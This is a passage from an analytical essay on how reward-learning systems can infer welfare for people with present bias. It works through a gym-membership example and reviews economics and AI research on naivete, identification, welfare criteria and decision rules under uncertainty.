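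The theorems show that a rival explanation exists, but they give no reason to believe it. Few people both enjoy signing up for a gym and suffer from being members whether or not they go. A learner with this information built in could reject the last set of payoffs, but the information would have to come from outside the observed behavior.

### Information that can settle the matter

With a little knowledge about the payoffs, the learner can sometimes work out what V ranks first without knowing β. Suppose the learner knows that the person gets no pleasure from joining, and that a member who skips has the same kind of day as someone who never joined. A naive person who still values joining above staying home must be planning to exercise, so β times the net benefit of exercising must exceed the cost of joining. Since β is at most 1, the net benefit alone must also exceed that cost, so V ranks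 joining and exercising first.

The same knowledge does not help with the sophisticated person, who dislikes joining equally under both sets of payoffs. The learner needs to know how unpleasant exercise is or how much good it does. Behavior in period 2 shows that half the benefit minus the effort is −1. If the learner finds out that the effort is 6, for example by asking people how they feel during a session, it can infer that the benefit is 10.

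A commitment can also reveal the missing payoff. Suppose the person can sign a contract in period 1 that makes them join and exercise. With the original payoffs, the sophisticated person values the contract at −1 + ½(−6 + 10) = 1 and signs it with probability 0.73. With the alternative payoffs, they value it at −1 − ½(1) = −1.5 and sign it with probability 0.18. The choice to sign shows how the person values effort and benefit when both lie in the future, which is the information a designer who already accepts V needs, but it cannot show which self is right.

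Without noise, the learner would see only whether the person signs. All payoffs that fit the sophisticated person's other choices have an effort cost of 1 plus half the benefit. The period-1 self then wants the contract only if the benefit exceeds 6, while V favors exercise once the benefit exceeds 4. A signature would therefore prove that V favors exercise, but a refusal would not prove the opposite, because the benefit could still be between 4 and 6. Even a signature is good evidence only if the person understood the contract and did not sign just to please whoever offered it.

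Watching the person in several settings helps if the same payoffs recur. Suppose the learner finds an activity that requires the same effort but brings the benefit that day. A person with the original payoffs would value it at 10 − 6 = 4, while someone with the alternative payoffs would value it at −1. This test works only if the effort and the benefit feel the same in the new setting, which the learner has to assume.

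Economists face the same problem when they study records of ordinary choices. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) prove in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that, for any values of β and δ, some utility function reproduces exactly how often sophisticated people choose each option in each situation. Even an analyst who knows these frequencies therefore cannot infer β or δ from them alone.

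Once β and δ are fixed, only one utility function fits the data because Abbring and colleagues set the utility of one option to zero in every situation, as is usual. They call this step "substantive" and note that the data cannot contradict it. In the gym example, the person has only one option in period 3, so doing the same would set the benefit of exercise to zero. Exercise would then appear only to reduce utility, and a learner that set β to 1 would never recommend it.

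Abbring and colleagues recover β and δ by comparing pairs of situations in which an action has the same immediate utility but leads to a different future. Suppose two gym members find exercise equally tiring, but the second stands to gain 4 more units from it later. If the first values exercising at −1 relative to skipping and the second values it at +1, the extra 4 units count for 2 now, so βδ is 1/2. A second pair, one period earlier, can separate β from δ, because a choice in period 1 can show how the person trades period 2 against period 3.

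This works in principle, but in their simulations the data give a precise estimate of the product βδ and only poor estimates of β and δ separately, and V depends on the separate values. In the gym example, βδ is 1/2 if β is 1/2 and δ is 1, and then exercising is the best outcome, worth 3. βδ is also 1/2 if β is 1 and δ is 1/2, but then joining and exercising is worth −1 − 3 + 2.5 = −1.5, and the person should stay home. Abbring and colleagues suggest that people's willingness to restrict their own future choices may be better evidence, though they know of no study that has used it formally in this kind of model.

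### When people finish a task

Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, show that the date on which someone files their taxes or finishes a report does not reveal β, even though procrastination is the best-known effect of present bias. In their model, a person has to complete a task by a deadline, and the cost and benefit of doing it vary randomly from day to day. The analyst cannot see the costs and benefits but knows that they come from the same distribution every day. The analyst also knows the exact probability that the person completes the task on each day if they have not yet done so.

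A person without present bias may also wait, hoping the task will cost less tomorrow. Suppose someone has two days to do a task. The cost each day is 1, 2 or 6, with equal probability, and β is 1/2. Tomorrow's expected cost is 3, which feels like 1.5, so they do the task on the first day only if it costs 1. Suppose someone else has no present bias and faces a cost of 1 with probability one-third and 4 with probability two-thirds. They also expect a cost of 3 tomorrow and do the task on the first day only if it costs 1.

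Both people finish on the first day one-third of the time. Judged by V, the first person makes a mistake whenever they wait at a cost of 2, while the second never does. An analyst who saw only the completion dates could not tell whether either of them needed help.

Heidhues and Strack prove that this holds much more widely. People become more likely to finish as the deadline approaches, whatever their β, δ and awareness of their own bias. Conversely, if the probability of finishing never falls from one day to the next, some distribution of costs and benefits explains the pattern exactly for any β and δ, whether people are fully naive or sophisticated. A rush of work just before the deadline therefore doesn't show present bias, even if the analyst already knows δ.

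Researchers often estimate β by assuming that costs follow a particular distribution. In one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, the person has no present bias and the true distribution is uniform. An analyst who instead assumes a normal, log-normal, logistic or extreme value distribution will estimate β between 0.561 and 0.819, depending on the distribution and on whether they assume naivete or sophistication, even if they know δ and the correct mean and variance. Some of the wrong models fit so closely that the error would be hard to notice with limited data. A reward learner that made the same assumption would wrongly infer that the person has a substantial present bias.

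As a remedy, Heidhues and Strack examine asking people each day how much they would pay to be rid of the task. For someone without present bias, the value of waiting comes from the chance of a better day, so it falls quickly as the days run out. It falls more slowly for someone with present bias. In their example, where the analyst knows that δ is 1, five days of answers provide almost no useful information about β, while 20 days give a tight estimate.

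Heidhues and Strack's model also complicates the use of students' self-imposed deadlines to identify those who know that they procrastinate. If costs and benefits come from the same distribution every day, someone with β-δ preferences never wants an earlier deadline, however well they understand themselves. On this analysis, students who choose earlier deadlines must expect their costs or benefits to change over time, or have preferences that the β-δ model does not describe.

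### What existing learners report

Several researchers have built or modeled learners for people with conflicting preferences. They get definite answers by adding assumptions of the kinds just described, and they also have to decide which utility to report.

Evans and colleagues' 2015 learner infers an agent's utilities and biases together, and they report utility without discounting. The learner's data are the agent's walks to restaurants through a small grid of streets, on several occasions and with different layouts. The basic version assumes that two branches of a donut shop are equally good, so if the agent passes one branch and ends up at the other, the learner can attribute this only to temptation or noise, not to a preference for the second branch. In one experiment, Evans and colleagues dropped this assumption and let the agent have false beliefs about which places were open. The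 learner and the human judges then both rated false beliefs and a preference for one branch as more plausible than time inconsistency.

The researchers defend their choice of utility by comparing the learner's conclusions with people's. From three restaurant visits, the learner had inferred a 59 percent probability that the agent preferred the vegetarian cafe. The researchers showed the same visits to 50 people, and 54 percent of them judged that the agent preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so the true share could be below half.

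Agreement with human judges supports the claim that the learner interprets behavior as people do. It is weaker support for treating the learner's inferences as a standard of welfare, because the judges were also judging from a distance, looking at a map without facing the temptation of a nearby donut shop. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative to human judgments as a priority for later work.

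A second learner replaces the sequence of selves with two systems that are present at every date. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) models a fast, automatic system 1 and a deliberative system 2, each with its own reward function and discount rate. System 2 can override system 1, but doing so reduces system 2's utility in proportion to what system 1 would lose. Suppose system 1 values a donut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, while system 2 values the donut at −1 and the smoothie at 1. Choosing the smoothie over the donut gains system 2 two units, so the person chooses it only if the reduction from overriding system 1 is at most 2.

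If the person chooses today what to eat tomorrow, both systems discount the result, but system 1 discounts it more heavily. With discount factors of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the person chooses the smoothie for tomorrow if the cost of control is at most 3.3. Someone whose cost of control is 3 will eat a donut today and order a smoothie for tomorrow.

Peysakhovich simulated such agents moving around a grid that contained a donut and a smoothie. A standard learner inferred that the agents liked donuts, because the ones that started near the donut ate it. A learner that used the correct two-system model inferred that only system 1 liked donuts. Peysakhovich made this task easier by giving the learner the true discount rates, data from starting points all over the grid, and only two items to value.

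This learner treats system 2's rewards as the person's true goals. Peysakhovich presents this as an advantage over models with a self at each date, because the analyst no longer has to ask which date's self matters. He adds that the welfare standard is consistent "provided we assume" that system 2's utility is the person's true utility. This condition makes the assumption explicit but doesn't justify it. The designer still has to choose between the two systems, and a critic who trusts on-the-spot choices can choose system 1.

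A similar assumption appears in work on online platforms. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) studies a platform that wants to make its users happy but observes only how long they stay. In the model, a user stays automatically when an item appeals to their impulsive system 1. Otherwise, their forward-looking system 2 decides whether to stay.

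Suppose each item that system 2 wants is worth 3 units, and looking at any item takes time worth 1 unit. One user wants ten items, looks at ten, and has a net gain of 20 units. Another wants only five but looks at ten because system 1 keeps them scrolling. They gain 15 units from the first five items and lose 10 in time, which leaves 5. The platform sees two sessions of equal length. If it tests a change that makes sessions longer, it cannot tell from their length whether the change gave people more of what they want or made it harder to stop.

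In this model, system 2 alone decides whether to visit the platform, and it takes the expected scrolling into account. So a visit, unlike a long session, is evidence of a net gain. This also explains why a user who spends hours on a platform may suddenly delete their account. Kleinberg and colleagues propose that platforms combine behavioral models with even small amounts of other data to learn which kinds of content cause the problem.

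They judge welfare by system 2 and call its preferences the user's "actual" ones. They acknowledge that one could instead say the person has two inconsistent sets of preferences, and they present their view as a perspective they have adopted. Their main result about session length depends on that perspective, because the last five items might not be a loss if system 1's enjoyment counted equally.

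More recent work has not settled which utility to report. Skalse and Abate observe that when preferences change over time, calling one policy better than another no longer has an unambiguous meaning. Yet they call the policy that is optimal under exponential discounting "correct" without arguing for that standard. Their theorems do not depend on it, since they also cover a designer who wants to predict what the person would do under another kind of discounting.

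Abdel Sadek and colleagues have a more clearly defined target, because their reward learner estimates a single true reward function that the person gradually learns to maximize. As the person improves, their behavior becomes better evidence of that function. A gym member who understands every payoff and still skips workouts will not improve in this way, so observing them longer does not bring a reward learner closer to V.

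*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a bias that does not fade with experience. The user tries several options repeatedly and updates their beliefs correctly, but misperceives the outcomes. Suppose the user notices only half of their successes with every option. An option that succeeds 80 percent of the time then seems to them to succeed 40 percent of the time. An observer who sees only their choices cannot distinguish them from a user who perceives outcomes accurately in a world where every option succeeds half as often.

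Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can do better by intervening than by watching passively if the bias depends on what the user already believes, as confirmation bias does. The observer makes a favorite option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased user who is confident enough explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. The test can fail for a bias that distorts outcomes the same way regardless of the user's beliefs. It is not known whether passive observation could ever reveal confirmation bias.

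The bias that Biechy and colleagues study makes people misunderstand what their options lead to. It therefore meets Bernheim and Taubinsky's test for a mistake, and a designer can justify correcting it without favoring one self over another. A sophisticated gym member does not misperceive anything. An intervention such as offering them a contract may reveal how much they value effort and benefit, but the learner outputs V only because its designer set it to remove β.

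## When the learner cannot tell naive from sophisticated

A reward learner rarely knows whether a person foresees their own present bias. The learner infers payoffs from behavior, and the same behavior can imply different payoffs depending on β̂, the β that the person expects to have later. So although β̂ appears in neither V nor any Uₜ, uncertainty about it leaves the learner uncertain about what is good for the person, even after a designer has chosen a criterion.

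### A false belief and a possible preference

Naivete is a false belief about one's own future choices. Present bias may be an error or a preference. In the gym example, we can measure their effects separately. Measured by V, the naive person who buys and skips gets 29, while the best outcome gives 33. A sophisticated person with the same preferences stays home and gets 30. One unit of the naive person's loss therefore comes from the false forecast, and the other three come from present bias.

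A designer can object to the first unit without deciding which self is right, because no self prefers buying and skipping to staying home. Objecting to the other three units does require that decision, because the period-2 self would rather not exercise. An assistant that corrects only false beliefs will leave the person at home. In the coupon example, correcting the false belief even lowers V.

Asheim studies a task in which naivete does clear harm. He assumes that the person's problem is their naivete and having no way to commit, not their preferences. As before, the task lowers the person's utility by 1 when they do it and raises it by 5 in the next period, with β at 1/2 and δ at 4/5. The person would most like to do the task next period, which is worth 1.2 to them now. Doing it now is worth 1, which they prefer to delaying it beyond the next period.

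Asheim describes partial naivete without using β̂. At each date, the person believes their current preferences will last into the next period with some probability r, which is 0 for a sophisticated person and 1 for a fully naive one. In fact the preferences never last, because the next self has a new present to favor. But unless r is 1, the person can attribute each change to bad luck, so they never have to revise r in light of experience.

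A sophisticated person does the task with probability 1/2 in each period, since waiting is then worth the same as acting. Someone with an r of 1/4 thinks their current self may get to carry out its plan next period, so they can act less often and still expect the task to get done. The table gives the results derived from Asheim's formulas.

| r | Chance of doing the task each period | Current utility of a self who still faces it | Long-run utility |
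|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.90 | 2.14 |
| 2/5 | 1/6 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 1/2 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asheim proves that in tasks of this kind, raising r up to a threshold makes every self who still faces the task worse off. Above the threshold the person never does the task, so more naivete makes no difference. His criterion and V differ on how often the person should act, but naivete makes things worse under both.

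The gradual decline depends on how Asheim defines partial naivete. Suppose instead that the person's β is 1/2 and they expect it to be 3/5 from the next period on. They will then expect their later selves to do the task with probability 7/8, which makes waiting worth about 1.17 and acting worth 1, so they never do the task. In this setting, any underestimate of present bias has the same effect, however small. A designer who partially corrects the false belief can therefore help the person in Asheim's model but achieves nothing in this one. Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2021) also allow for people who mispredict their self-control as well as their present bias.

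Asheim's finding does not extend to every decision. Heidhues and colleagues model people who explain away their own surprising behavior, and measure welfare by the preferences these people believe they have and wish they had. They prove that naivete always lowers welfare when new information shifts the best choice in the same direction in every period, as learning that exercise is healthy would. When people are uncertain about the best time to act, naivete can raise or lower welfare.

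### Removing choices that rest on false forecasts

Bernheim and Rangel's rule is to drop choices that rest on a misunderstanding, including a false forecast of consequences. They state the rule for choices in general, and their theorem on the β-δ model assumes perfect foresight, so what the rule implies for naive people is an inference, not one of their results.

In the gym example, a naive buyer expects joining to lead to E, but it leads to S, so the rule removes this staged choice. The rule keeps the later decision to skip, because a member in period 2 knows what both options involve. It also keeps any choice made with full commitment, since that requires no forecast of later behavior. A sophisticated person's staged choices rest on correct forecasts, so the rule keeps all of them.

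For the naive person, the choices the rule keeps give the same ranking as a domain of decisions settled at one date. P* ranks E above H and H above S, and E is the only optimum. The rankings match because a naive person in period 1 always plans the available outcome with the highest U₁, expecting their later selves to share their current view of the future. If the plan works out, they get what they would have chosen under commitment. If it doesn't, their forecast was false, and the rule removes the choice.

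For the sophisticated person, P* ranks none of the three outcomes if the domain includes every conceivable decision tree. If the domain includes just the trees made from E, H and S, the only ranking is H above S. Either way, P* would recommend exercise to a person who does not foresee their present bias, but not to a person with identical preferences who does. A defender might answer that P* should respect the sophisticated person's well-informed choice to stay home when E was available, but the naive person would have made the same choice with a correct forecast.

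Bernheim and Rangel's proposal for extreme cases, such as dementia, could remove this difference. When most of a person's choices are suspect, they propose replacing the deleted ones with the choices of similar, unimpaired people. For a naive person, the obvious substitute would be a sophisticated person with the same tastes. The sophisticated person's decision to stay home would conflict with the naive person's committed choice of E over H, so P* would no longer rank those two outcomes. However, a naive person still makes many sound choices, so the case for substitutes is much weaker than in dementia.

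According to a footnote in the same article, an analyst who understood a mistake well enough could instead keep the choice and treat it as a choice among the options the person thought they had. The naive buyer thought they were choosing E over H, so on this reading the purchase is evidence for E. Bernheim and Rangel suspect that current science usually can't support such reinterpretation. A reward learner that fits β̂ reinterprets choices this way automatically, but its interpretation is only as reliable as its estimate of β̂.

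A learner that doesn't know the person's type doesn't know which choices to remove. For doubtful cases, Bernheim and Rangel advise treating the choices as provisionally suspect and checking whether including them changes the conclusions. Here the learner could report P* with and without the staged choices. Suppose the domain contains only trees made from E, H and S. Without the staged choices, P* ranks E above H and H above S for both types. With them, P* no longer ranks E above H for a sophisticated person, who stays home when they could have joined and exercised. It no longer ranks H above S for a naive person, who buys and skips when they could have stayed home. So neither comparison holds in both reports for both types.

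### What staying home shows

Skalse and Abate show that behavior leaves the payoffs ambiguous even when the learner knows the person's type. To isolate the effect of not knowing the type, suppose the learner knows everything about the gym example except the type and the benefit of exercise. Joining costs 1, exercising costs 6, β is 1/2 and δ is 1. The learner's prior assigns probability 1/3 to each of the possible benefits, 6, 10 and 14, and probability p to the person being naive, whatever the benefit.

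In period 1, joining and exercising is worth −1 + ½(benefit − 6) relative to staying home, or −1, 1 and 3 for the three benefits. In period 2, the person exercises only if half the benefit exceeds 6.

| Benefit | Naive person | Sophisticated person |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Stays home | Stays home |
| 10 | Buys and skips | Stays home |
| 14 | Buys and exercises | Buys and exercises |

Now suppose the person stays home. A naive person does this for one of the three benefits, and a sophisticated person for two. The probability of staying home is therefore p/3 + 2(1 − p)/3, or (2 − p)/3. Dividing the probability of each explanation by this total gives the second column below. The remaining columns show how much better E is than H.

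| Explanation | Probability | By V | By U₁ | By U₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, benefit 6 | p/(2 − p) | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Sophisticated, benefit 6 | (1 − p)/(2 − p) | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Sophisticated, benefit 10 | (1 − p)/(2 − p) | +3 | +1 | −1 |

The expected long-run gain from steering the person to E is

[−p − (1 − p) + 3(1 − p)]/(2 − p) = (2 − 3p)/(2 − p)

This is positive exactly when p is below 2/3. If p is 1/2, the three explanations are equally likely and the expected gain is 1/3.

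A learner that assumed the person was naive would infer a benefit of 6 and advise them to stay home. A learner that assumed they were sophisticated would consider benefits of 6 and 10 equally likely, expect a gain of 1, and advise them to go to the gym. The two learners would give opposite advice even though they saw the same decision, used the same β and judged welfare by the same criterion.

This uncertainty affects the other criteria differently. By U₁, the expected gain is −p/(2 − p), which is negative unless the person is certainly sophisticated, in which case it is zero. By U₂, exercising is worse under all three explanations. The Pareto criterion doesn't rank the outcomes under any of them, because the period-2 self always prefers H and the period-3 self always prefers E. Asheim's version leaves out the period-3 self, so it does rank the outcomes, but the ranking depends on the explanation.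 Staying home dominates if the benefit is 6, while signing a binding contract to exercise dominates if it is 10.

When the benefit is 10, a partially naive person buys if their β̂ is above 0.6 and otherwise stays home. So the learner can set p to the probability that β̂ is above 0.6, without estimating β̂ exactly. Even this probability is hard to estimate, because experiments have given different estimates of how naive people are.

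If the person instead buys a membership and skips, the learner can identify both the type and the benefit, because only a naive person with a benefit of 10 does this. Under V, exercising is better than skipping by 4 and better than staying home by 3. V would still favor exercising if more than three benefits were possible, because a naive person buys and skips when the benefit is between 8 and 12, and V ranks E above H for any benefit above 7. A learner can thus be more confident about which option V ranks highest for someone whose plan failed than for someone who sensibly never joined.

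### What a binding offer adds

Suppose the person has declined to join, and an assistant then offers, still in period 1, a contract that binds them to join and exercise. If the benefit is 6, the contract is worth −1 to either type, so the person refuses it. If the benefit is 10, the contract is worth 1 to the sophisticated person, who signs. A refusal doesn't show whether someone with a benefit of 6 is naive, but the learner no longer needs to know, because V favors staying home for both types.

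The offer raises expected V by 3(1 − p)/(2 − p), while steering everyone to the gym raises it by (2 − 3p)/(2 − p). The difference, 1/(2 − p), is the probability that the benefit is 6, times the one unit of V lost when someone with that benefit exercises. If p is 1/2, steering everyone gains 1/3 and the offer gains 1. Learning only the person's type would gain 2/3, because the assistant could leave naive people at home but would still have to send every sophisticated person to the gym without knowing their benefit.

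The separation is this clean only because there is a gap between the possible benefits. If the benefit were 7.5, exercising would raise V by 0.5, but the contract would be worth −0.25 in period 1, so the person would refuse it. The refusal would then wrongly suggest that they were better off at home.

As with any commitment, signing the contract doesn't show which self is right. A designer who judges welfare by U₂ will count the contract as a harm of 1 unit, because it forces the period-2 self to exercise.

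### When both types save alike

In the gym example, naive and sophisticated people sometimes behave differently, and confusing them can lead to bad advice. But Robert Pollak proved in 1968 that the two types save the same amount if their utility is the logarithm of consumption.

Suppose a person has 12 units of wealth to consume over three periods and earns no interest, with β = 1/2 and δ = 1. A naive person maximizes ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃), so they consume 6 in period 1 and plan to consume 3 in each later period. In period 2, they again favor the present and consume 4, which leaves 2 for period 3.

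The sophisticated person knows that the next self will consume two-thirds of whatever it receives. If they leave it w units, they value the future at

½[ln(⅔w) + ln(⅓w)] = ln w + a constant

The next self's lack of restraint affects only the constant, so it makes the first self less satisfied with the future but doesn't change how much an extra unit of saving is worth. The sophisticated person therefore also consumes 6, then 4, then 2. A learner could not tell the two types apart by watching them save, even over many such lifetimes.

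*Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?* (Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper, 2024) extends Pollak's result to utility functions of the form c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), where θ measures how strongly a person resists uneven consumption. Logarithmic utility is the case where θ is 1. The paper finds that, under any pattern of discounting, the sophisticated person saves at least as large a share of their wealth as the naive person if θ is 1 or more, and no larger a share if θ is below 1. The table shows how much a person with 12 units consumes in the first period.

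| θ | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 8.00 | 8.28 |
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 4.97 | 4.93 |

When θ isn't 1, precise data could in principle separate the types. The differences here are small, but Groneck and colleagues report that they can be large over a longer life at plausible values of θ.

The proof requires each self to consume a share of wealth that does not depend on how much wealth it inherits. Uncertain labor income and limits on borrowing break this condition, so the amount a person saves today affects the share their next self consumes. A sophisticated person takes this into account and a naive person does not, so the two can save differently even with logarithmic utility. Real saving data may therefore contain some information about whether a person is naive or sophisticated, but a learner can use it only with a good model of the person's income and access to credit.

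In the logarithmic case, not knowing the type does little harm to the learner's inferences about welfare. The learner would infer the same β for either type, and consuming 4 units in every period maximizes V for both. The type still matters for predicting who will accept help. The sophisticated person would give up about 3 percent of their wealth to bind themselves to consuming equal amounts in the last two periods. The naive person expects to do that anyway, so they would give up nothing.

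These results also bear on whether to correct naivete. Groneck and colleagues note that governments might hope to raise saving by making people aware of their inconsistency. With logarithmic utility, awareness would not change saving. With θ = 1/2, it would reduce saving, and in the example above V would fall from 5.51 to 5.47 if we measure utility as the square root of consumption.

### Expected welfare and the problem of scale

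A learner that remains uncertain can report an average over the explanations, as the calculation for staying home did, and a designer could also average over criteria. Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, develop this approach for a planner who does not know which of a person's conflicting preferences to respect. They assume that the person has preferences by which a planner should judge welfare, and that the person's choices reveal these preferences in some circumstances, but that the planner may not know which circumstances those are. The planner gives each candidate set of preferences a weight and maximizes the weighted sum of utilities, much as economists weight the utilities of different people.

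A reward learner would also have to average over β̂ and the payoffs because, unlike Naik and Reck's planner, it doesn't already know what the person would choose in every circumstance. Averaging gives the learner a complete ranking that accounts for how likely each explanation is and how much is at stake. When p is 1/2, for example, the learner accepts a two-thirds chance of losing 1 for a one-third chance of gaining 3.

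The average requires utilities from different explanations to share a scale, which can't be inferred from the person's choices. Multiplying every payoff by 5/3 in the two explanations with a benefit of 6 raises the benefit to 10, the effort to 10 and the cost of joining to 5/3. The person behaves exactly as before, but exercising now lowers V by 5/3 instead of 1. Steering the person to E is then worthwhile only if p is below 4/9 instead of 2/3, so the recommendation reverses when p is 1/2. On the original scale, people who stay home because of a low benefit get less out of exercise than others do, whereas on the new scale they get as much out of it but find both exercising and joining more unpleasant.

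Averaging over criteria raises the same problem. Suppose that p is 1/2 and the designer gives V a weight of w and U₁ a weight of 1 − w. Exercise has an expected gain of 1/3 by V and an expected loss of 1/3 by U₁, so the average favors exercise if w is above 1/2. But the designer could equally well use U₁/β, which implies the same choices but counts the present double instead of halving the future. The expected loss is then 2/3, and the average favors exercise only if w is above 2/3. At a w of 0.6, the two versions of U₁ lead to opposite recommendations.

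Economists often measure utility in money to avoid such problems. Naik and Reck show that this works only under two strong conditions. The person must be equally well off under every candidate in some starting situation, and any given amount of extra money in that situation must add the same utility under every candidate. With present bias, the date of the payment affects whether the second condition holds. A unit of consumption in period 1 adds 1 to both V and U₁, while a unit in period 2 adds 1 to V and 1/2 to U₁. Measuring in period-1 money leads to U₁, and measuring in period-2 money leads to U₁/β. Naik and Reck argue that the problem is fundamentally like deciding how to compare the welfare of different people, and they don't claim to have solved it.

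They do find one case in which it doesn't matter whether present bias is considered an error. In their version of the model with many selves, a planner who gives every self equal weight ends up with the long-run view either way. A designer who accepts equal weights would not need to choose w. But Caplin and Leahy show that what equal weights imply depends on how the selves regard the past, so this result doesn't hold for every model of the selves.

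The probabilities p and w also respond differently to evidence. Seeing the person stay home lowers the probability of naivete from 1/2 to 1/3, and a contract can settle what the benefit is. Neither is evidence about w. If the learner reports only a single expected utility, users cannot tell whether more data would change it. Some critics would add that if no self is right, w is not a probability. Naik and Reck let a planner treat w as a weight expressing a judgment about the selves, but the planner must then defend that judgment.

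### Agreement and worst cases

The learner could instead report only the comparisons on which all the candidates agree. For the person who stayed home, V and U₁ rank H above S under every explanation, and U₂ ranks them equally. The learner can therefore advise against buying and skipping without estimating p, choosing w or finding a common scale.

A learner that requires every possible explanation to agree cannot report whether exercising is better than staying home, even if the designer has settled on V. Suppose p is 0.99. The chance that the person is sophisticated and has a benefit of 10 is then about 1 percent, but this is enough to prevent agreement that the person should stay home. To get an answer, the designer has to exclude unlikely explanations, and the result depends on the cutoff they choose. Naik and Reck developed their rules partly because requiring agreement so often leaves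 a planner without guidance.

A worst-case rule always gives an answer. In its simplest form, the learner scores each action by its welfare under the least favorable explanation and picks the action with the highest score. Measured by V, exercising gives 29 in the worst case, where the benefit is 6, and staying home always gives 30. The rule therefore selects staying home even when the learner is almost certain that the person would gain 3 by exercising.

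The answer changes if the learner minimizes the largest possible missed gain. Steering the person to the gym can leave them 1 unit worse off than staying home would have, while letting them stay home can leave them 3 units worse off than the gym would have. The learner would then choose the gym, again regardless of p, so two reasonable forms of caution lead to opposite choices.

Naik and Reck consider a less extreme rule for a planner who finds several sets of weights plausible and cannot choose among them. The planner calculates a policy's expected welfare under each set and judges the policy by the lowest result. We can apply this rule to the learner's uncertainty about type. If the designer thinks p is between 0.3 and 0.6, the lowest expected gain from steering is about 0.14, so the rule recommends steering. If p could be between 0.4 and 0.8, the lowest figure is a loss of 1/3, so the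 rule recommends leaving the person at home. Evidence matters under this rule if it narrows the range, but the designer still has to decide which values are plausible.

Worst-case rules that cover several criteria still have the problem of scale, because the designer has to compare a loss measured by U₂ with a loss measured by V to know which is worse. If U₂ is among the criteria, it will also tend to determine the result, because it ranks exercise below not exercising under all three explanations, and by a larger margin than V or U₁ ever does.

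Naik and Reck's examples suggest that a better way to be cautious is to look for policies whose value doesn't depend much on which preferences are correct. They find that an extreme default can look attractive to a planner who regards people's tendency to stick with defaults as a bias, but performs badly if that tendency reflects something people care about. A more robust default is the option people would choose if opting out were no trouble.

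### Asking the person

The contract for the person who stayed home is similarly robust, at least by V and U₁. Under each explanation, it does at least as well as both steering them to the gym and leaving them alone. But suppose that considering the offer lowers the person's utility by half a unit, whatever they decide. By V, the offer is then better than leaving them alone only if p is below 0.8, because above that they are too likely to refuse. The offer is still better than steering for any p above zero.

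A learner could also ask questions without offering a contract, but asking whether the person would use a free membership would reveal little. Sophisticated people would say no whether their benefit was 6 or 10, and a naive person with a benefit of 6 would be undecided. Asking whether the person would like to be made to go would separate a benefit of 10 from a benefit of 6, if they answered honestly. Asking how tiring they find exercise and how much better they feel afterward would also separate the two. A naive person may be able to answer these questions accurately even though they cannot predict their own behavior.

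But the answers may rest on other false beliefs. Heidhues and colleagues describe a smoker who makes accurate forecasts only by misjudging the harm. A learner that tested those forecasts would conclude that such a person is sophisticated and then infer the wrong payoffs. Asking how the person would respond to a new incentive is more likely to expose the false belief.
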